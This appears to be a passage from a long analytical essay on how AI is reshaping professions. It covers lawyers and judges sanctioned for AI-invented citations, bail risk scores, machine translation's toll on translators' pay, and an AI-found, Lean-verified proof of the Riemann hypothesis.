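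Lawyers sanctioned over AI use can lose more than money. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that one federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case and made him pay the other side's costs, up to $10,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another court that ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in legal fees and recommended that the Alabama bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

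Some of these penalties fall on clients, who can't easily check their lawyers' work. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck a brief that cited two nonexistent cases and misdescribed about a dozen real ones, and dismissed the clients' appeal. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing a murder conviction filed police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

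The penalties don't seem to have deterred many people. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes Charlotin describing a day when ten cases came from ten different courts. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that it wouldn't happen again and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

### Why lawyers don't catch them

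Lawyers skip checking whether a case exists, though it takes about a minute, and one reason is that the fakes look right. Schwartz told the court that his fake cases had proper captions, judges from the correct places and analysis that sounded authentic. Before language models, someone who could produce all that had usually read the case, so a well-formed citation was decent evidence of research. A chatbot can now produce one in seconds without any research.

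Chatbots also give lawyers a conclusion about a case before they have read it. A lawyer who searches a library or database reads a case to learn whether it helps, so most of the checking is done before the case reaches the brief. A lawyer who uses a chatbot has to do that reading afterward. If a brief cites 20 cases, confirming that they all exist might take 20 minutes. Spending 15 minutes on each to see whether it supports the argument would take five hours, which could be more time than the chatbot saved.

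Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes this point about office work generally and predicts that busy people will cut corners. It cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers skipped checking mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

More accurate models save lawyers from some mistakes but also make checking less rewarding. If one citation in 500 is fake, a lawyer who checks every citation will find about one fake in every 25 briefs of 20 citations each. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same trouble watching a display on which almost nothing happened.

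Courts have a protection that hospitals lack, because the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes. Avianca's lawyers noticed Schwartz's fake citations before the judge did. But opponents don't always look, and judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to report the other side's invented citations. According to the ABA Journal, judges in at least two cases denied such lawyers their fees or the ruling they wanted.

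### Judges who withdrew their orders

Two federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 because people in their own chambers had used AI. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, summarised the complaint that the opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. His chambers prohibited this, but he had announced the policy only by word of mouth.

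Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were never in the case, quoted phrases that the law doesn't contain, and relied on statements from four people who don't appear in the record. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had drafted the order with the help of Perplexity, an AI search tool.

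Both judges said that somebody had put an early draft on the public record before the usual checks, which would make this a filing error more than a failure of checking. But Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's corrected order still cited a case that doesn't exist, so his chambers missed the fake citation even after the state had complained. In October 2026 an appeals court sent the lawsuit to a different judge because of what it called "extraordinarily grave errors", but it didn't sanction Wingate.

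Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches printed copies of the cited cases. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing, which dismayed some advocates of the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Such a ban is hard to apply because, as Neals notes, ordinary legal research tools now have AI built in. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* cites a Northwestern University study in which more than 60% of federal judges used AI tools in their judicial work.

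### Risk scores that judges set aside

Judges are much more reluctant to rely on a machine's prediction of what a defendant will do. A risk score works like the parole table in Meehl's comparison, except that it may also predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. An American judge often has only minutes to decide whether to release a newly arrested person or demand cash bail, so a good prediction ought to be useful.

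*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City records to estimate how useful an algorithm's predictions could be to judges deciding whom to release before trial. If judges had released people in the order the algorithm recommended, they could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These are simulations, and nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

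Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, such as theft and drug offences, so that judges could find low-risk offenders to keep out of prison. Judges could ignore the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences, but judges departed from the recommendations so often and so systematically that neither public safety nor the incarceration rate detectably improved. Their 2019 working paper adds that people with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. Over time, though, judges appeared to use the scores less (Stevenson and Doleac).

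Young defendants benefited most from these departures. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so a 19-year-old convicted of theft may score much higher than a 45-year-old with a similar record. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives the 19-year-old a shorter sentence may fully accept the prediction but think punishment should also depend on blame. Simulations such as the New York one count that choice as a mistake, so they probably overstate how badly judges predict.

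Habit also explains some of the resistance. Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Comparing the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, further weakens the case for the scores. A judge deciding on bail saw a risk assessment in a randomly chosen set of cases and worked without it in the rest. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, across 1,891 cases, the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*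 (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), found that the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have given worse results than the judge's decisions.

The Wisconsin judge therefore seems to have lost nothing by giving the score little weight. The trial covered one county and a simple points system, while the New York researchers used machine learning on a large set of records, so a better tool might have done better. On this evidence, judges certainly use risk scores less than the designers hoped, but it is less certain that using them more would be better for defendants and the public.

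Lawyers and judges respond differently to these tools because their incentives differ. A lawyer facing a blank page can save hours of work by asking a chatbot for help. A judge who sees a risk score still has to make the decision, usually has a view already, and saves little time by agreeing with the score. Judges are also more likely to be blamed for releasing someone than for jailing them. If someone with a low score commits a murder after release, reporters will name the judge, but nobody learns that a person in jail would have caused no trouble.

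### Law students with AI tools

The invented citations show what happens when lawyers use AI badly, but they are weak evidence of whether it helps lawyers on average. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial in which 127 upper-level law students did six tasks typical of junior lawyers' work, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. For each task, a student had OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, a legal tool called Vincent AI that looks up sources and bases its answers on them, or no AI.

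Both tools clearly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity, which combines quality and speed, in five of the six tasks. The gains ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but some of it rested on invented material. Work done with Vincent contained about as many inventions as work done without AI. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2023), had found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. In two years, the tools went from mostly saving time to also improving the work. Connecting them to a database of real cases removed most of the extra risk of invention.

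Students working on set tasks have no client to lose and no opponent checking their citations. They also have less knowledge to give the tool than a specialist would. The study can't show what happens to lawyers' skills after years of drafting with the tool.

### A language model as the judge

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran give language models a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The earlier researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision.

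Precedent is legally relevant, while the defendant's charm should matter much less. But the judges were influenced by the defendant's charm and not detectably by precedent. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the reverse, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts, but none made the model behave more like the judges.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a case in which the judge first had to work out which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges did so about half the time.

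If judging means applying rules to facts, the model is already better at it than the judges in these experiments. The judges might have done better with clerks, more time and real parties in front of them, but that would hardly explain why they responded to sympathy but not to precedent. People also want some mercy from a court, and that objection is harder to answer. Virginia's judges gave young offenders shorter sentences than the risk scores recommended, which a strict rule-follower would not have done. Legislators could write that leniency into the rules, and a model would then presumably apply it to every young defendant, including those a human judge disliked.

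The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes interim guidance that cautions federal judges against delegating decisions to AI. Judges and their staff may use AI for other work if they check everything it produces, and they remain accountable for the result.

### Who answers for the work

American courts have reached a similar position on lawyers' use of AI. Judge Castel wrote in 2023 that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over what they file. Under the federal rules, anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims.

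Courts and regulators elsewhere have reached similar conclusions, whatever the excuse. An Australian lawyer had used an AI feature in his ordinary legal software, but the regulator still barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years. When a Spanish lawyer blamed a database for 19 invented decisions, the Constitutional Court considered the source irrelevant. Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who once worked for Donald Trump, got three fake cases from Google's chatbot and passed them to his own lawyer, who filed them. The judge didn't punish Cohen, partly because Cohen could expect a licensed lawyer to check the cases.

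In Abbott's terms, this is subordination. The program works under the lawyer's direction, as a junior lawyer would, and the lawyer keeps the client, the fee and the responsibility. The profession gives up very little, which helps explain why lawyers have adopted these tools more readily than they have accepted chatbots that advise clients directly.

The rule also suits legal citations better than the equivalent rule suits diagnoses. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, and the opposing side has a reason to do so. An overly optimistic reading of a real case is harder to catch because the reader has to know that area of law well, and Lovett expects such readers to become rarer.

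## Translation and mathematics, two kinds of expertise without a licence

Lawyers can let a chatbot draft a brief and still keep the client, because the court wants a lawyer's signature on it. No similar requirement protects translators and mathematicians. In most countries anyone may sell a translation, and anyone may publish a proof. Neither occupation had a licensing board to appeal to when machines learned to do its central task.

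### From translating to correcting

Google released its translation app in 2010 and switched to neural networks a few years later. By 2023, when other office workers were starting to worry about ChatGPT, translators had been competing with AI for more than five years, according to Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

A company that wants a manual translated into German usually hires an agency. The agency used to send the English text to a freelancer and pay by the word. Now it often runs the text through software first and pays the freelancer a lower rate to correct the result, which is called post-editing. A hypothetical translator who earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour makes $50 an hour. If the agency pays 5 cents a word for corrections, the translator has to correct 1,000 words an hour to earn the same. A translator who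 corrects 750 words an hour makes $37.50, which is 25% less money for 50% more text.

Correcting machine translation isn't easy either, because neural systems write smoothly even when they get the meaning wrong. A post-editor can't just look for awkward sentences. If the software drops a "not" from a safety warning, the sentence still reads well, and only someone who compares it with the original will notice. Post-editors have a similar job to Bainbridge's plant operators, but they are paid by the word.

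*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research that calls the arrangement "Digital Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who split work into timed steps, a method Braverman attacked. The comparison is only partly right. Translators lose the first draft, where they made most of the decisions about meaning and tone, but a good post-editor still needs to know both languages. Post-editing pays as if it took much less skill than translating, although doing it well takes nearly as much.

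### Jobs and pay

In 2025 Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two Oxford economists, compared 695 American local labour markets and found that translator employment did worse where people took up Google Translate more. In their essay for the Convoco foundation, they put the effect at about 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. The figure includes many jobs that were never created, so it is not a count of dismissals.

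Cities with many immigrants may use Google Translate more and differ in other ways that could bias the comparison, but immigrants also create work for interpreters, which should push the result in the opposite direction. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method meant to isolate the part of adoption unrelated to local demand for translators. The national total is less certain than the local pattern because translators often work remotely. A job lost in Ohio may have served a client in Texas, and a comparison between cities does not capture that well.

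*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* avoids this problem by comparing languages instead of places, using orders on a large freelance platform when Google introduced neural translation. Orders fell considerably for the languages that the new system covered, and they fell more for standardised texts than for creative ones.

The decline has since become visible in national figures. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wages are consistently below those of the workforce as a whole. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes, but they fit the two studies. The article suggests that an inferior tool seldom replaces specialists all at once, but first takes some of the new work and lowers what people think the rest is worth.

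Meanwhile the translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, by Convoco's figures. So customers are still paying for translation, but a smaller share of the money seems to reach translators.

### Buyers who can't read what they bought

A furniture company that sells in Japan needs a translator because nobody on its staff reads Japanese, so it can compare translators' prices but can't tell an excellent translation from a passable one. Patients know about as little about medicine, but they can rely on the doctor's licence. The company has only the agency's assurance that the translation is good.

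In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how buyers who can't judge quality can drive good sellers out of a market. Suppose a careful translation is worth 14 cents a word to a buyer and a careless one 6 cents, and half the translators are careful. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about 10 cents. If careful translators need 12 cents to make a living, they leave, and only the careless ones remain, at 6 cents. Software lowers the price further, because the cheapest draft now costs almost nothing and reads well.

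Whoever paid for a translation also seldom hears about its mistakes. A customer in Osaka who can't follow the assembly instructions for a shelf will probably blame the product rather than the translation. *Not lost in translation*, a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned that low accuracy was a threat even as machine translation helped people communicate. The software has improved a lot since then, and much of what it translates, such as menus and landlords' text messages, is text nobody would have paid a translator for.

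### Where somebody has to answer for the words

Translators have a firmer hold on work that carries legal responsibility. In Spain the Foreign Ministry appoints sworn translators, and a registry office will want a foreign birth certificate translated and stamped by one of them rather than translated by an app. The translator may use software for the draft, but the client is paying for the stamp, so this part of the trade has something close to a licence.

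Interpreters, who translate speech, have some protection for their work in court. American federal courts must use a certified interpreter, if one is reasonably available, in cases that the government brings. Poor translation can also undermine a police search. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, which *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) cites, a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish came out as something like "Can I find the car?" In 2018 a judge threw out the drug evidence because the driver had not clearly consented.

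The same paper cites a 2021 study by Breena Taira and colleagues of Google Translate in emergency departments. Google Translate preserved the overall meaning of 82.5% of the discharge instructions tested, ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. Current systems are better, but a doctor who speaks no Armenian still can't tell when one has failed. A 2024 federal rule required American health providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts.

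Such rules protect the role more than the pay. A hospital can satisfy a review requirement with post-editing, at post-editing rates.

No rule protects literary translators, but publishers sell the quality of the prose, and the smaller fall in creative orders on the freelance platform suggests that this helps, though perhaps not enough. The Society of Authors, a British union that includes many literary translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who answered, 36% said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. These figures may be too high, because people with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a survey, but it took place little more than a year after ChatGPT came out.

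### A proof in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how unevenly the prime numbers can be distributed.

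Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In the note, he put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, which he later admitted was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that "most is unnecessary in the end". A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

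A written proof leaves out steps that its readers can fill in. For example, the sum of two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, is even because it equals 2(*m* + *n*). A reader accepts this at a glance, but a Lean proof must also contain the rule that turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*), and a small program called the kernel checks that the rule applies. The kernel checks every step in this way, back to the axioms, the few assumptions on which everything else rests.

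Something can still go wrong in four places. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed them eight days before the release, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through his list the day after it:

- The formal statement might not mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a version that experts had vetted.
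- The code might not compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- The code might prove a lookalike, for instance by redefining a term. Volunteers put the library's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
- The kernel might have a bug. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

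The last risk was plausible. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that powerful AI models found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and similar checkers during 2026. Breitner had just written a new checker, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT was one of the first people to run the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log that covers 175,187 files of code and confirms that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude's help, so the same AI helped to write the proof and to check it. This matters less than it might seem, because the kernel and the other checkers determine the result, and other people ran them too.

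### Checking the work instead of the author

Andreas Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and nearly all of them are wrong. Experts can't read them all, so they have relied on the author's standing to decide which deserve months of their time.

A mathematician's reputation could even make checking their proof seem pointless. In 2020 Johan Commelin considered spending a year or more putting a proof by Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, into Lean. Commelin told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he feared people would say "we already knew this, Peter proved it", although Scholze wasn't entirely sure of the proof. He went ahead only after Scholze agreed to say publicly that the check was worth doing.

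Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the correctness of a formally verified proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". Unlike a licence, a Lean check certifies the work rather than the person who does it. The kernel would have accepted the same 17 million lines from a stranger with no degree. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians most like being able to work with people they have never met.

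A human-written proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, written by Alessandro Masullo, which another well-known mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil said that several readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. One day of computing had settled more about Alpöge's proof, which was more than sixty times as long, than months of expert reading had settled about Masullo's.

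Reputation still has some value. Maier thought Alpöge's record as a serious number theorist was one reason to take the announcement seriously, and people had to be willing to spend their time and computers on it. A Lean check also covers only the code. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't correspond to the written proof.

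Translation has no equivalent of the kernel that checks proofs in a proof assistant, because nobody can write down in code what makes a translation faithful. Buyers still have to trust somebody or accept the risk of a bad translation.

### What mathematicians think their work is for

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September 2026 started an argument about AI's role in mathematics. Three days later, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also objected that AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks and rushing to announce solutions, which left no time for a proper account or for crediting earlier work.

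In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis but objects that many mathematicians, himself included, lean towards solving problems and treat understanding as the means. He didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. His objection is important because he isn't defending the companies. If the declaration describes only one kind of mathematician, it understates what the other kind has lost.

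Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well", since mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a proof. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The computational biologist Lior Pachter, in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), thinks the declaration flatters the profession, which in his view didn't take good care of its students and ideas before AI either.

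### Credit and refereeing

If machines can produce proofs in bulk, being first to prove something is a poor guide to whom a department should hire. Tao wants less prestige for proving a result and more for explaining it, refereeing it, and working it into the textbooks afterwards. His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By that rule, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not yet publishable when it came out, though it was correct.

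*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, treats results as the work of specific authors who take credit and responsibility for them. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer applies a similar principle to his own papers. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he traces sources, rewrites AI material in his own words, and discloses AI use that affects the mathematics.

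Lean could take over checking correctness, leaving referees to judge whether a result is new, interesting and properly credited. Tao thinks journals could use AI to filter submissions but will still need human referees. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026), who opposes all use of AI in the field, doubts that many people will volunteer to referee. Journals already struggle to find a single referee for good papers, and checking a flood of machine-written ones "sounds boring".

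Weinreich also gives an example that weakens the hope that explaining proofs will remain human work. After an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, Tao explained the counterexample on his blog and disclosed that he was reporting thoughts he had obtained from AI.

### Students and the choice of problems

Supervisors often give students a problem for what they will learn from it. Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11 and failed, but he came away with a better understanding of sequences than lessons alone would have given him. Lovett worries that law firms lose their reason to give juniors drafting work once a machine drafts well. A mathematics department, however, never needed the student's answer. Tao wants tight limits on AI in training because students are meant to learn from doing the work.

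Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, had already stopped taking graduate students because he couldn't promise them a research career, according to Weinreich. He then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

Choosing a problem that will stay unsolved for the length of a doctorate has become harder. In an experiment that Weinreich describes, the mathematician Ronnie Cheng finished a paper in combinatorics and, before releasing it, gave the same project to an AI system called Danus. Without access to Cheng's work, Danus produced an equivalent proof. Tao cites a controlled test on ten unpublished research problems. For seven of them, at least one AI system produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

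Losing ordinary problems to AI would hurt students much more than losing the most famous ones, which were hardly used for training students anyway. In May, Howlett (2026) reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis.

### A proof that nobody has read

Four days after the release, Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that the AI's output isn't properly a proof, because people have to be able to share a proof and learn from it.

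That seems too strong. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold without that assumption, whether or not anybody understands why. But the hypothesis was also supposed to lead people to new ideas about prime numbers, and a file nobody has read can't do that yet. The Lean and Mathlib communities themselves called for work to explain the new ideas.

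A proof that nobody has read therefore does only part of the profession's work. In Abbott's terms, many mathematicians are moving towards intellectual jurisdiction, keeping control of the theory while letting something else do the proving.

### Lost income and a new purpose

Neither translators nor mathematicians fought a legal battle over their core task, since neither had a law to enforce. Mathematicians are fighting in other ways. More than 100 of them founded the Association for Human Mathematics in September 2026, which had about 700 members by the end of the month. Weinreich wants departments to reserve posts for people who avoid AI.

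So far translators have lost work and pay, while mathematicians are arguing about what their work is for. The most likely reason is how they are paid. A translator sells a text to a buyer who wants only the text. A university pays a mathematician a salary for teaching and research together, and other mathematicians decide whom to hire, so an AI proof doesn't stop anyone's pay. But translators have had machine competition since 2010, and in 2012 they could also have said they were only rethinking their role. Mathematicians have had serious competition for only a few months, so they may still lose work and pay.

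Three developments would show that this reading is wrong. If universities and funders cut posts and doctoral places in pure mathematics over the next few years, and cut them more than in fields that AI has affected less, then mathematicians were following the same path as translators, only later. Weinreich expects politicians to ask "why a human should be paid to prompt a computer". If hiring committees and prizes keep rewarding whoever proves a theorem first, then mathematicians have written about the new purpose without adopting it. And if models learn to explain their proofs better than people can, the new purpose will be as vulnerable to AI as the old one.

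Comparing languages can test whether machine translation has lowered translators' pay. If pay has fallen just as much for languages that machines still translate badly, the cause is probably something else.

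## Which explanations and forecasts fit the cases

Translators have lost pay but mathematicians so far have not, probably because of who pays them and for what. Several broader theories are meant to explain what happens to any profession when machines can do its work, and their predictions differ enough that comparing them with the cases is useful.

### Professional work split into tasks

Richard Susskind, a legal scholar, and his son Daniel, an economist, expect machines to do most professional work eventually. In *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), they argue that because nobody can know everything, society struck a "grand bargain" with the professions. It gave each profession the right to provide certain services, often exclusively, and trusted it to look after the knowledge behind them. They think this bargain now leaves most people unable to afford good advice.

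The Susskinds expect change to come task by task. When a firm breaks a lawyer's work into parts, it can give the routine ones to cheaper staff or to software. A nurse with a diagnostic program might do work that used to require a doctor. In the medium term, the Susskinds expect professionals to move into new roles, such as data scientist or process analyst. In the long run, they expect "a steady decline in the need for human professionals", according to a passage from their 2015 book quoted in Infolaw's *The Future of the Professions*.

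Many professionals reply that machines can't exercise judgement. The Susskinds say this objection rests on the AI Fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. They made the mistake themselves in the 1980s, when they thought no computer could beat the best chess players because a champion like Garry Kasparov couldn't explain his moves well enough for anyone to program them. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997 by examining up to 330 million moves a second. The Susskinds argue that clients ask for a professional's judgement because they are uncertain, and that a machine may be able to reduce the uncertainty in some other way.

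Richard Susskind was still making this argument in September 2026, telling professionals that "our clients don't want us. They want the outcomes we bring" (Rose 2026, *Susskind*, Legal Futures).

The argument is convincing for diagnosis, where the doctor's judgement is mostly about what is wrong with the patient. It is less convincing for sentencing, because a better prediction wouldn't change the mind of a judge who thinks young offenders deserve mercy, as some in Virginia do.

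Willems, Hotan and colleagues (2025) object to the way the Susskinds divide up work. In *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, they argue that the tasks in a job depend on each other, so automating one changes the rest and often creates new work. They cite a study of the Dutch police, who introduced an algorithm to predict crime and then needed people to interpret its predictions for managers. These interpreters gained a good deal of influence over how officers worked.

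Nick Abrahams, a lawyer who co-founded an online legal service, writes in the Law Gazette that there are more lawyers than ever, although Richard Susskind published *The End of Lawyers?* in 2008. Abrahams expects cheaper advice to bring in clients who couldn't afford it before. He also says his own company struggled to sell legal help with no lawyer involved. The company's experience is useful evidence about paying customers, but its sales wouldn't include people who ask ChatGPT for free.

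Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, also rejects predictions of the end of lawyers and judges. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), he accepts that assessing injury damages could become largely mechanical but says people will remain irreplaceable to other people. Even if he is right, the courts might need far fewer lawyers and judges.

Growth in a profession today doesn't refute a forecast about the long run. Daniel Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, points out that machines have always both replaced workers in some tasks and raised demand for them in others. People who feared mass unemployment in the past underestimated the second effect. He argues that AI could weaken that effect, though he calls this possible rather than inevitable. Richard Susskind wrote that if AI companies' leaders are right about the speed of progress,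 "there will be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035".

### New claims to abstract knowledge

Abbott's theory predicts that a profession losing a task will redefine its work in more abstract terms. Mathematicians who now say their work was always about understanding are a good example, as is the AMA's list of doctors' lasting responsibilities. The interpreters in the Dutch police are a new group forming around the machine's output.

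Generative AI makes such regrouping harder. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* that older software only found things, such as suspicious transactions in a company's accounts, whereas the new tools appear able to interpret and advise. They ask how professionals will claim jurisdiction when other occupations and clients can use the same tools.

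### Whether machines take the easy tasks or the hard ones

In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks are left. They assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, and that each worker must do every remaining task in the job.

Suppose 100 people are ranked by expertise from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest), and a job has two tasks. Anyone ranked 10 or above can copy figures into a ledger, but only those ranked 80 or above can spot fraud. The job requires both, so 21 people qualify.

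- If software spots the fraud, 91 people can do what remains. More of them enter the job, and pay falls.
- If software copies the figures, nobody new qualifies. The 21 spend the whole day on fraud, get through more of it, and earn more.

In the second situation, Autor and Thompson also expect employment to shrink relative to other jobs, because fewer people are qualified for work that has become harder on average. They acknowledge that it could also shrink because each worker gets so much more done that customers need fewer workers.

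They tested this using data on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost the easier part of their job and were left with problems to solve, while inventory clerks lost the harder part and were left counting and stocking.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
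|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The same pattern held across occupations. But Autor and Thompson found that jobs tended to shrink when they lost tasks and grow when they gained them, however difficult the tasks were. The two effects can work against each other.

The data end before generative AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that standard task-based models assume displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs. Licences also complicate the prediction. If software made the hard part of a doctor's job easy, nurses could do the rest only where the law let them, so the fall in doctors' pay would depend on nurses' scope of practice as much as on the software.

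### Licensing boards that protect their members

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who wrote *The Licensing Racket*, thinks licensing boards keep useful technology from the public. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she describes a programmer who was selling schools and hospitals a system that recognised the faces of people who shouldn't be on the premises. Tennessee's board of alarm installers decided that this made him an unlicensed alarm installer. Getting a licence would have taken months, and by then his competitors had caught up.

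Licensing boards consist mostly of members of the profession. Allensworth says these members know their trade well but not the effects of regulating it. She predicts that the boards will resist AI until something forces them to change, as the pandemic did with remote medical appointments. In law, she expects much of the work that now requires a licence to stop requiring one, and she welcomes this.

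The argument that licensing boards act to protect their members is easy to make about alarm installation, because few people would think that work needed a licence. It is harder to make about drugs that can stop a patient's breathing, where a board might block a product both to protect its members and because the product is dangerous.

### Somebody to hold responsible

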